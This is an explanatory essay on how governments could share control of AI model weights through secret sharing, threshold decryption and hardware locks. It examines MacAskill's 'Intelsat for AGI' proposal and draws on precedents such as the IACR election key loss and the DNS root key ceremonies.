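# Splitting AI model weights among states: secret sharing, secure computation and the limits of a technical veto

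## What it means to divide control of a model among states

Several proposals for international AI projects would use cryptography or special hardware to divide control of a trained model among governments, so that none could run the model without the consent of others. The idea combines shared ownership of a valuable or dangerous asset under a treaty with the cryptographic practice of splitting a secret so that several people must cooperate to use it. A treaty alone can only forbid a member from taking the model for itself, while a working technical veto would prevent this or at least make it slow and expensive.

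### Weights, inference and deployment

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in large models) that training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good. The weights are arranged in layers. In a forward pass, each layer computes on the previous layer's output, until the last layer produces the output of the whole model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and it consists of forward passes. A language model runs roughly one for each word or word fragment it produces. Training adds a backward pass, which uses the error in the output to calculate how each weight should change. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, for instance by selling its answers over the internet or installing it in a ministry's data centre.

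Anyone who has the weights file, the fairly short program that combines its numbers, and enough suitable computers can run a model without help or permission from the people who trained it. RAND, the American policy research institute, warns that an attacker who obtained the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports an estimate that stolen weights would give full use of a model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. Anthropic's chief information security officer told VentureBeat that he spent probably almost half his time thinking about how to protect the weights file.

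Companies that want to keep control of a model therefore keep the weights on their own machines. Customers send queries and get answers back, and the company can refuse a query or close an account. It loses that control once it hands over the weights. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the copy problem: the recipient of a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit stops the recipient from passing it on. If one government holds the weights and the computers, the others are its customers and it can cut them off, but if every government gets a copy, each can use the model as it likes.

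Bluemke and colleagues compare shared control of a model to a safety-deposit box with several keys. They think it would be useful when several parties have pooled data, computers or researchers to build a model, or when the parties have different interests in how it is developed and deployed. Both conditions would hold in a project that several governments fund.

### Consent to every pass

Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave the problem a precise form in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They asked whether two or more parties can jointly train a model so that every forward and backward pass requires each party's consent, and called this shared model governance. Neither a vote before the model goes into service nor a right to inspect the data centre meets this demanding standard, because in both cases the passes go on whether or not a given party still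 agrees.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, also describes requiring all parties to agree, but applies the requirement to training or inference, either of which can be covered without the other. It lists collaboration between state-backed research institutes as one possible use. Because requiring unanimity lets any one participant halt everything, proposals for governments tend towards a threshold rule, under which any *t* of *n* share-holders can act together but fewer than *t* cannot.

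### "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill outlined how such a project might look for a named group of countries. His note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It proposes an organisation to build AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

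It would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan is left out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and China could buy in later as an ordinary member. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

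Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52%, on the assumption that it would not accept less, and the other eight founders share 15%, or a little under 2% each on average. The rest goes to later investors (only the countries among them may vote) and to countries that follow the project's rules. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

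Only the second condition gives the eight smaller founders real influence, and MacAskill proposes to back it with cryptography. If this proves "technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model's weights and give a part to each founding member, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agreed. For this purpose the United States counts as one founder, whatever its share of the votes.

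MacAskill says openly that the purpose is to guard against defection by the United States. In his example, the American government takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. This would not require an invasion, because half of the project's computing capacity would be on American soil. He adds remote kill switches for the data centres as a separate safeguard. An earlier version of the idea was meant to slow the spread of the technology. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a report on the satellite precedent, suggested distributing encrypted chunks of the weights among the founders so that members would not learn too much from one another. By 2026 the concern had shifted to one member taking full control.

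The proposal's only technical detail is a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, which suggests "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method". The draft treaty in the appendix has no clause on encrypting weights, so it would not create the cryptographic veto. It also omits part of the voting rule that the veto is supposed to enforce, because major decisions require only two thirds of the vote share, with no separate count of founding members.

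MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not currently plan to pursue the research further. He is also less sure than he was that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will get companies to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). These doubts about the need for the project don't affect whether the encryption would work, which matters to any group of states that wants to hold a model jointly.

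### Four designs that fit the same provision

The provision does not specify what is divided into "parts", and engineers could build at least four quite different systems that roughly fit it.

The simplest reading is that the states hold a **shared key**. The project encrypts the weight file with one key and splits that key into nine shares. Any six shares restore the key, but any five reveal nothing about it. When six governments pool their shares, a computer decrypts the file, and the model then runs like any other, at normal speed. The references to decryption and the footnote on Shamir both support this reading.

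Engineers could instead split the weights themselves and run the model by **computation on shares**. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* outlines a scheme in which the model's creator divides each weight into several shares and gives them to different parties, whose computers then work out the model's answer together without anyone assembling the weights. This is a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result without seeing each other's secret inputs. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, computes on data that stay encrypted throughout, so the parties need to split only the key that decrypts the result. Both techniques make the model much slower to run.

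Martic and colleagues proposed **division by layers** because they judged the encrypted methods too slow for training large networks. In their example, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the pass. This adds little computation, but each party has its layers in usable form, and an attacker can try to retrain the missing ones. The DeepMind group went on to measure how difficult that is. Division by layers also fits a six-of-nine rule poorly. If nine states each hold different layers, all nine must take part, unless the project gives several states copies of the same layers.

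A **hardware lock** relies on the chips, rather than on mathematics, to enforce shared control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. The device would encrypt weights before they left it, possibly so that only particular other devices could decrypt them. The power to set the rules could rest with the chip's owner or, at the other extreme, with "a quorum of states". With such a quorum, the chips in the nine-member project would obey only instructions signed by six governments.

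### Blocking release, blocking use, stopping use

A government that asks for a veto over a model might want to block its first release, block each use of it, or stop its use later. The four designs do not all give these powers, and a treaty that refers only to "consent" does not specify which of them a government has.

If states can block the first release, nobody gets a working model until enough of them have agreed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called model locking: chips encrypt the weights during training, and deployment or transfer then needs approval from an outside body, or from several parties jointly. This suits decisions that governments take once, after tests and negotiation, but they can use the power only once. After six states have decrypted a file, the copy problem returns in full, and a seventh government that later regrets the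 decision can't stop the others from using the model by withholding its consent.

Martic and colleagues wanted a way to block each use of a model. Computation on shares gives states this power, and so does division by layers until someone rebuilds the missing part. In practice, no official would approve individual passes through the model, because a single long answer from a language model takes thousands of them. Each state would keep a machine connected that does its part automatically, and would refuse by disconnecting it. Bluemke and colleagues expect that an outside party with a share in governance would know how and when the model runs. A state that takes part would know when, but it might not know how, because a protocol that hides users' inputs from the share-holders leaves them unable to tell a medical question from a military one. They could then only veto all use or allow all of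 it, unless the designers added some way to check the purpose.

A state can have the power to stop later use without taking part in every pass. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that expire, and chips that stop working unless they install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If renewal needed six signatures, four unwilling founders could stop the model by withholding theirs, although they might have to wait for the current period to end. Not every member would welcome this, since any four could stop a model that another country had come to rely on. Petrie and colleagues also discuss the opposite arrangement, in which a state receives irrevocable private access to a model that it can neither copy nor alter.

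The distinction matters in MacAskill's own scenario. Suppose the project uses a shared key, as his footnote suggests, and the United States seizes the data centres. If the weights are still locked, it gets an unreadable file and the veto has worked. If six founders have already agreed to deploy, the weights are probably in the memory of American machines in usable form. The weights are also exposed before release, because the computers that train a model ordinarily work with its weights unencrypted, and the founders would presumably want to test the model before voting on it, which means running it somewhere. So the shared key protects against seizure only between the end of training and the first use, provided that nobody kept a copy. I think that has some value, but it is much narrower than protection against a government that defects "after creating AGI", which would require one of the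 other two powers.

### Dishonest members and the host state

Cryptographers classify the participants in a protocol by how they might misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, while a malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. For example, a semi-honest government would perform every step correctly but store every message it receives and have its codebreakers analyze them. A malicious government might send false numbers to corrupt the result or trick another member into revealing its share. Protection against malicious parties generally takes more computation and communication, since the others need some way to check each message.

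Even among allies, it is risky to assume nothing worse than semi-honest behaviour in order to use a more efficient protocol. The weight-encryption provision exists only because the founders might not be able to trust one of their own, and a government that would seize data centres would hardly hesitate to send a false message. The assumption would also have to hold for as long as the model stayed valuable, through changes of government in nine countries. No protocol protects against collusion beyond its threshold. If six of the nine founders secretly pool their shares, they can reconstruct the model, and the other three may never find out.

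The hardest case is the host state, the government on whose territory the computers stand. Martic and colleagues assumed an adversary who has everything except the parameters that the other party holds. A host state comes close to this, since it may well have the code, the training data, its own share and the machines. It can send soldiers or engineers into the building and read the memory of a server that has just decrypted the weights. Even computation on shares protects against the host only if enough of the shares are physically elsewhere. If six founding states put the computers holding their shares in the same American data centre to save time on communication, the US government could quickly seize all six shares, even though each legally belonged to a different government.

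Hardware locks are directly exposed to this problem because the host holds the locked chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their enclosures would have to withstand tampering by states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a more modest standard, under which tampering need not be impossible as long as it leaves evidence, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. That standard may be enough for verifying a treaty, but it looks weaker for a veto over a model, because a host that has broken the lock and copied the weights can start running them before the other members see the evidence.

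## Encrypting the weights and sharing the key

The shared-key design uses a method from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. For six of nine founding states, it would take 126 locks and 56 keys per state. Shamir replaced the padlocks with a polynomial, so that each participant keeps a single number.

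### Points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, meaning one whose highest power of *x* is *t* − 1. To share a secret among *n* holders so that any *t* can recover it, a dealer chooses a polynomial of that degree, with the secret as its constant term and random numbers as the other coefficients. The first holder gets the polynomial's value at *x* = 1, the second its value at *x* = 2, and so on. Every term except the constant is zero at *x* = 0, so any *t* holders can recover the secret by reconstructing the polynomial and evaluating it there.

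The dealer does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret 42, and the prime is 97. The dealer draws the coefficients 17 and 5 at random, which gives f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

| Holder | Value of the polynomial | Share (modulo 97) |
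|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 17 + 5 = 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 42 + 34 + 20 = 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 42 + 51 + 45 = 138 | 41 |
| 4 | 42 + 68 + 80 = 190 | 93 |
| 5 | 42 + 85 + 125 = 252 | 58 |

For any polynomial of degree two or less, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Holders 1, 2 and 3 therefore compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 41 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would use the multipliers 6, −8 and 3 and get 527, which also leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

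Suppose that only holders 1 and 2 pool their shares. They can calculate that 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 = −96, which is 1 modulo 97, so they know that the secret equals the third share plus 1. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each would give a different secret. If the secret were 0, for example, the polynomial 80x + 81x² would have given them the same two shares. Because the dealer chose the coefficients uniformly at random, all 97 possibilities are equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. The modulus is essential because in ordinary arithmetic with positive coefficients, holder 1 could tell from a share of 64 that the secret was smaller than 64.

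A six-of-nine rule works the same way with a polynomial of degree five. The mathematics allows any *t* and *n*, so choosing them is a political decision. Drafters need to define the threshold because conventions differ. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, use *t* for the degree of the polynomial, so recovery takes *t* + 1 shares. A treaty annex that specified only "threshold six" could mean six governments or seven.

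### Sharing the file or sharing the key

Weights are numbers too, so the project could apply the scheme to them directly. A two-byte weight has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so the dealer could work modulo the prime 65,537 and draw a new polynomial for each weight. Shamir similarly recommended cutting long data into short blocks.

Splitting the weights themselves produces large shares, because in a scheme with perfect secrecy a share can't be smaller than the secret. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes (TB), so each of the nine states would have to store about 2 TB. The dealer would need about 10 TB of random numbers, and six states that wanted the model back would have to bring together 12 TB of shares. Governments could afford this. Splitting the weights this way makes sense if they intend to compute on the shares without ever reassembling the model, but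 it is wasteful if they only want to lock the model up.

Encrypting the weights first makes the secret much smaller. The project encrypts the file once with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 32-byte key, and splits only the key into shares. The nine shares total about 288 bytes, and each can be printed on a card and put in a safe. Shamir had this use in mind, noting that encryption can protect data, but encrypting the key only produces another key to protect. A single copy of the key could be lost in one accident or act of sabotage, while extra copies would give thieves more chances to steal it.

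The smaller shares give a weaker guarantee, because perfect secrecy now covers only the key. The weights are safe only as long as nobody can break the cipher, though the cipher seems likely to hold. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, written for the US standards institute NIST, describe AES-256 as quantum-resistant, meaning that cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers as well.

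The founders also need access to the encrypted file. If the only copy were in an American data centre, the United States could block the other eight by deleting it. Every founder can safely keep a copy, because the file is useless without the key.

### Dishonest dealers, holders and combiners

Plain Shamir sharing works only if everyone is honest. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described two ways to cheat. A dealer can hand out false shares at the start, and a holder can submit a false share when the group tries to recover the secret.

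In the example above, suppose holder 3 submits 50 instead of 41. The group then computes 51, and the other holders cannot tell from the arithmetic that it is wrong. Holder 3 knows it added 9, so it can subtract 9 from the result to learn the real secret, while the others are left with a useless number.

A dishonest dealer could do more damage by handing out false shares. If it gave random numbers to three of the nine founders, the model would open only when all the other six took part. Each of the six would have an individual veto that the treaty never granted, and the three excluded founders would have no influence. If the dealer gave false shares to four founders, no group could recover the key, although the dealer would still know it.

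Verifiable secret sharing prevents both kinds of cheating by letting everyone check the shares. Feldman credited the idea to Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch. His version needs no exchange of questions and answers, which he thought would make it usable even for sharing a secret among an entire nation. The dealer disguises each coefficient by publishing a known number raised to that power. In the example, the dealer could publish 16⁴², 16¹⁷ and 16⁵, all modulo 389, which are 25, 370 and 221. (Powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps, so they fit the example.) Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so holder 3 can calculate 25 × 370³ × 221⁹ and compare the result with 16 raised to its own share. Both are 269 modulo 389, so the share of 41 is valid. The false share of 50 would give 325, so anyone could detect it.

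The disguise works because it is hard to recover an exponent from the result when the numbers are large, a task known as the discrete logarithm problem. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (Chen and Lindell, 2024) proves a variant secure even when most participants cheat. A six-of-nine project needs this because it is supposed to withstand five colluding founders, a majority of the nine. The proof does not guarantee that the procedure will finish, so a hostile government could make the key ceremony fail. It could not, however, leave the honest founders who complete the ceremony with inconsistent shares.

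Publishing this sort of commitment is risky when the key must stay secret for a long time, because a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. Brandão and Peralta warn that if the parties publish one for an AES-256 key, the whole arrangement becomes vulnerable to quantum attack, even though the cipher alone is not. An adversary could save the published numbers today and use them to recover the key once such a computer exists.

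Verifiable sharing also leaves the dealer holding the key. Distributed key generation removes this problem by making every founder a dealer. Each picks a random number, shares it verifiably among all nine, and then adds up the nine shares it holds. The sum of several polynomials is another polynomial, whose constant term is the sum of the original constant terms. So the founders hold shares of a key equal to the sum of their nine random numbers, though no one has calculated that sum. In Chen and Lindell's version, the founders commit to their contributions before revealing anything about them, so that a government cannot wait for the others and then choose its own number to steer the result. The procedure takes two rounds of messages.

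A risk remains when the founders use the key, because a machine that combines six shares reconstructs the key and could store a copy. Shamir's example was a company device that signs cheques. It reads the cards of three executives, makes a temporary copy of the signature key and later destroys it. Nine governments would have to trust that such a device had destroyed its copy. Threshold decryption lets them avoid relying on that trust. Brandão and Peralta define a threshold scheme as one that performs a cryptographic operation "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

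This requires a pair of keys. The founders publish a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and hold shares of the private key, which decrypts. In the example, the private key is 42 and the public key is 16⁴² modulo 389, which is 25. To send a message, someone picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies the message by a mask of 25², which is 236 modulo 389. The sender also transmits 16², which is 256. To recover the mask, holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise 256 to the power of their own share and get 302, 272 and 7 modulo 389. They combine these results using the earlier multipliers 3, −3 and 1 as exponents, and 302³ × 272⁻³ × 7 gives the mask, 236 modulo 389. The group can then remove the mask and read this one message without any holder revealing its share or anyone reconstructing the private key.

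For a 2 TB file, the project would combine the two kinds of encryption. The developer generates a new AES key for each model, encrypts the weights with it, encrypts the AES key with the founders' public key, and deletes the unencrypted AES key. If six founders later approve a release, they jointly decrypt that model's AES key, and the other models stay encrypted. The founders could in principle also run AES jointly, but Brandão and Peralta note that ciphers of this type tend to be inefficient when several parties share the work, and a 2 TB file contains 125 billion AES blocks. Running AES jointly would also be pointless if the result were still usable weights.

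The cryptography is well understood, but the standards are not ready. A large quantum computer would break the discrete-logarithm encryption in the example, so threshold decryption for a quantum-resistant system would be the cautious choice. In their call, Brandão and Peralta invite proposals for this kind of threshold decryption, based on the ML-KEM standard. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for 30 September to 13 October 2026, and full submissions come after them.

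### The copy made before the encryption

These protocols protect a key from the moment it exists, but by then the model has already existed in plaintext. Under Forethought's proposal, the project contracts development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their machines would hold the usable weights in memory and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, in case a machine failed. A checkpoint from the last days of training might be almost as good as the finished model, so partners who want to know that nobody kept a copy have to ask about every checkpoint and backup as well as the final file.

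A copy would be fairly easy to hide. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transmit them in under half an hour. A dishonest developer could instead keep only the 32-byte AES key, which has to be in the memory of the machine that encrypts the weights. Anyone who keeps that key can later decrypt one of the files that the project has distributed to its members. Distributed key generation does not prevent this, since it protects the founders' private key and not the AES key that the developer generated.

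Mathematics cannot assure the partners that no other copy of the weights remains. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a company that has deleted five copies cannot prove that there wasn't a sixth. Shamir described a smaller version of this problem, writing that when executives leave a company, their share is deleted only if they make it inaccessible even to themselves.

The assurance has to come from people and procedures. Inspectors from other founding states would need to be in the data centre before training began. They would have to monitor outgoing traffic, account for every storage drive, and watch the encryption and the wiping of the machines. They would also have to confirm that the encrypted file contained the model. Otherwise, a developer could encrypt 2 TB of random bytes, lock the AES key correctly and keep the weights, and every check on the founders' shares would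 still succeed.

Forethought's draft treaty covers only part of this. It defines a secure model as one that cannot be stolen even through a state-level cyberattack, which addresses outsiders but not a contractor that already has the weights. It also makes the project the owner of the models, so the members would have a legal claim against a company that kept a copy. That claim would be worth little if the company had acted on its government's orders. Chips that encrypt the weights during training could reduce the exposure, though the members would then have to trust the chips.

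How much the problem matters depends on when a government decides to defect. One that plans to defect from the start can arrange for a copy of the weights during training, and the encryption will hardly slow it down. But a government may turn against the project later, for example after an election. If its predecessor kept no copy, the new government has only an encrypted file and one share of the key.

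### Consent that a state cannot take back

Shamir's cheque-signing company keeps control because it needs the key for every cheque. If one of the three executives changes their mind, the company needs another signatory before it can issue the next cheque. A model's operator needs the key only once, to decrypt the weights, and would then load them onto many machines to serve its users. Threshold decryption keeps the founders' private key safe, but it doesn't protect the decrypted weights.

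A founder that regrets its consent can destroy its share, and all nine can replace their shares or encrypt the model again under a new key. None of this affects weights already in the operator's memory. The founders could demand that the operator delete those weights, but they would again need proof that no copy exists.

The founders could make release less final by sending the key only to chips that can prove which software they are running, or by running the model under homomorphic encryption with a shared decryption key. With the shared key alone, they keep influence only over the next model. If each version has its own AES key, four founders who dislike how the operator used one model can refuse to unlock its successor. This could matter a good deal because models go out of date quickly, provided that the developer has not kept an unencrypted copy of the successor.

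### Storage, theft and running costs

Despite these weaknesses, the design is useful for a model that nobody is running yet. Testing and negotiation might take months after training ends, and the founders might decide that a model is too dangerous to deploy but worth keeping for research. As long as no plaintext copy remains, a government that seizes the storage site would still need shares from five other founders to decrypt the weights.

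A spy or hacker who copies the stored file is even worse off, since they start with no shares and would have to obtain one from each of six governments. A thief might still manage this by stealing one share a year. Brandão and Peralta use the term "mobile adversary" for an attacker who gradually compromises more parties, and they ask submitters to discuss how their schemes could recover from one.

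The usual defence is to refresh the shares, as Shamir suggested in 1979. The holders add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, which changes every share but leaves the secret unchanged. In the example, adding 3x + 7x² turns the shares 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58 into 74, 33, 16, 23 and 54. The first three new shares still give the secret, 42. A thief who combined the old first share with the new second and third shares would get 12. Chen and Lindell use the same procedure to expel a member. The others refresh their shares and give the departing member nothing. The old shares stop working only if the holders destroy them. If six founders keep their old shares, they can still combine them, whatever the project has since decided about membership.

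Running this scheme takes little communication or computing power. The founders exchange a few short messages when they create the key, refresh their shares or approve a release. An ordinary server can decrypt 2 TB in minutes, roughly as fast as it can read the file from disk.

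## Choosing how many states must agree

The threshold in a secret-sharing scheme is a voting rule enforced mathematically. If the threshold is six of nine shares, any six governments that combine their shares get the key, even if the treaty doesn't entitle them to it. Five governments get nothing, even if they have a good case. Courts don't have to enforce this rule, but they also can't grant exceptions to it.

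The rule is also stricter than an ordinary vote. Many voting bodies count only the votes of members who are present and don't abstain, but the key always requires the same number of shares, however many of the nine holders take part. A government that abstains, has lost its share or can't be reached therefore has the same effect as one that votes no.

### Which coalitions can act

If six of the nine states must agree, 130 different coalitions can decrypt the weights (84 of six states, 36 of seven, nine of eight and one of all nine). Any four states can block decryption, because the others would have only five shares, but no founder can block it alone. The United States would host half the computers, yet 37 of the 130 coalitions exclude it (28 of six states, eight of seven and one of eight).

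The choice of members matters as well as the number. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance has five of the nine shares, so with a threshold of five it could decrypt the file on its own. Six is the lowest threshold at which it needs one other state to agree. At that threshold, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have the other four shares, can block decryption only if all four refuse.

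### Where the lock and the treaty disagree

Forethought's main text requires a major decision to have the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty keeps only the first condition. With 52% of the votes, the United States can block a major decision under either version, since everyone else together has at most 48%. It cannot block decryption, because it holds only one of the nine shares. The other eight founders could lose the vote and still decrypt the weights, and they could run the model on their own territory, which would hold half of the project's computing capacity.

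The mismatch could also let founders block a release that the treaty had made lawful. Under the draft treaty, the United States needs about 14.7 percentage points from other members to reach two thirds of the vote. Countries outside the founding group could hold up to 33 points, so a release could pass without support from any other founder. Any four founders could then block it by withholding their shares.

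The United States might not need outside votes at first. If no country had bought the 23% of equity set aside for later investors, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. (This assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.) It would need outside votes once other countries had bought slightly more than one point.

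Drafters need to decide which of the two rules they mean, because the way the shares are distributed, not the treaty's wording, will determine which groups of states can unlock the weights. An American negotiator who had insisted on 52% of the votes would probably object to the 37 coalitions.

### Weighted shares and access structures

The usual fix is to give some members more than one share, but copying the equity percentages would be a serious mistake. The founders together have 67 points of equity, of which the United States has 52, or 78%. If the project allocated shares to the founders in proportion to their equity and set the threshold at two thirds of the founders' total, the United States could decrypt the weights by itself, which the encryption is supposed to prevent.

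It is safer to start from the coalitions that should succeed. Suppose the founders want to require the consent of the United States and any five other states. They can give the United States four shares and every other state one, and set the threshold at nine of the twelve. The United States and five others have exactly nine shares. The other eight states together have only eight, as do the United States and four others. Of the original 130 coalitions, this rules out the 37 that exclude the United States and leaves 93. Any four of the other eight states can still block.

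Assigning weights to states cannot produce every rule. Suppose decryption should require at least three of the Five Eyes and at least two of the other four founders. All five of the Five Eyes plus one other founder should then fail, and so should two of the Five Eyes plus all four others. Counting repeats, these two coalitions contain seven Five Eyes members and five others, which is enough to form two coalitions that should succeed. No assignment of weights can therefore keep both failing coalitions below the threshold while letting both of the others reach it.

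A general access structure, which lists the coalitions that may recover the secret, avoids this limit. Designers can often build one by splitting the key in layers. In the earlier example with the prime 97, the secret 42 can be written as the sum of 60 and 79, because their total, 139, leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. If the dealer draws the 60 at random, neither number alone reveals anything about the secret. The dealer shares 60 among the Five Eyes so that any three can recover it, and 79 among the other four states so that any two can, which means decryption requires both groups.

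The same method could enforce both conditions in Forethought's main text. Recovering one part of the key would require six founders, and recovering the other would require holders of two thirds of the votes. The second part would be harder to administer because every voting country, including investors such as China if it bought in, would need key shares, and the project would have to issue new ones whenever equity changed hands.

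Large weights also add overhead if the protocol treats a member with 52 shares as 52 separate participants. Agarwal, Babel and colleagues describe a form of threshold decryption whose communication does not grow with the weights, in an abstract circulated by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025). For 100 participants with a total weight of 5,000, they report about a fiftyfold saving over the simple method. The difference would hardly matter for a nine-state project with twelve shares.

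If six states' shares are enough to decrypt the weights, no access structure can let a seventh state block them by objecting, because the six still have their shares. A clause such as "any six founders, unless Germany objects" works only if Germany's share is required for decryption, in which case Germany's failure to respond has the same effect as an objection.

### The price of a veto

Giving states more power to block access also makes it more likely that the project can't open the file when it wants to. Suppose each of nine states has a 95% chance of being able and willing to respond in time, independently of the others. The chance that all nine respond is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so a rule requiring unanimity would fail more than one time in three. A rule requiring six of the nine would fail only if at least four states didn't respond, which happens about once in 1,560 attempts.

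| Threshold (of nine) | States needed to block | Coalitions that can act | Coalitions without the US | Chance that enough states respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 256 | 93 | 99.997% |
| 6 | 4 | 130 | 37 | 99.94% |
| 7 | 3 | 46 | 9 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 92.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 63.0% |

On these numbers seven-of-nine looks attractive, since any three states could block and the lock would still open 99.2% of the time. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that each state responds with probability 0.95. If the probability were 0.8, six-of-nine would succeed 91% of the time and seven-of-nine only 74%. The weighted rule that requires American consent succeeds about 95% of the time even when that probability is 0.95, because it can never succeed more often than the United States responds.

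The assumption that states respond independently is even weaker. Allies consult one another, depend on the same networks and often take the same side in a crisis. Suppose the Five Eyes always respond or fail together, while each state still responds 95% of the time. When the bloc is missing, only four shares remain, so six-of-nine fails about once in 20 attempts instead of once in 1,560. The unanimity rule succeeds more often, 77% of the time, because there are fewer independent points of failure.

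Shared weaknesses also make theft easier. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of stealing each of the nine shares, the chance of getting six or more would be about one in 870,000. If the Five Eyes used the same type of storage device, so that one flaw exposed all five of their shares, the chance would rise to about one in 108. Buying each state's device from a different supplier might therefore improve security more than raising the threshold from six to seven.

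### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its election of directors and officers because it had required all three trustees to take part in decrypting the result. The trustees were the members of the election committee, and each held part of the key material for Helios, the voting system that encrypted the ballots. The unanimity rule was meant to stop any two of them from colluding to read individual votes or learn the outcome on their own.

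One trustee irretrievably lost their private key. The other two had submitted their parts of the decryption, but the system could not produce a result. IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. It also announced that it would move to a two-of-three threshold and give trustees a written procedure.

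At 95% reliability per trustee, that change raises the chance of success from 86% to 99%, but it also lets two trustees collude, which IACR's original design was meant to prevent. IACR could also repair the damage easily by asking its members to vote again. A model project that permanently lost four of its nine shares would have to repeat the training, unless someone had kept a prohibited plaintext copy.

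### The key to the internet's root zone

The domain name system lets computers find the servers behind internet names. A signing key at the top of the system, in the root zone, lets computers check that the answers they receive are authentic. IANA, part of the internet coordination body ICANN, has involved outside volunteers in managing the key since 2010.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets different thresholds for different tasks. Each of two sites has seven officers, three of whom must attend for routine signing. Another seven people hold shares of a master key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. A project with nine states could likewise require fewer signatures to renew permission for a model already in service than to release a new one.

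Both sites are in the United States, in California and Virginia. The officers come from around the world, and people directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or the registry company Verisign may not serve, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. The officers hold keys to the deposit boxes that contain their credentials, but the boxes are inside IANA's own safes, so the operator could physically force them open.

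Two problems tested the arrangement in early 2020. The first was a safe lock that failed the day before a ceremony and took about 20 hours of work over two days to drill open (Davies, *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*). The second was the pandemic. At the end of March, Davies wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, while others could not get flights. He was not confident of reaching the normal quorum. ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, 2020).

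IANA lists the Californian site's seven officers at that time under Tanzania, Russia, Portugal, Iceland, Mauritius and Uruguay, which had two. That spread gave good protection against a local accident or pressure from one government, but none against an event that stopped travel almost everywhere.

One contingency option was to drill open the officers' deposit boxes. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN instead arranged for four representatives to send in their credentials, according to its *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*. IANA staff acted as their surrogates while the representatives took part remotely.

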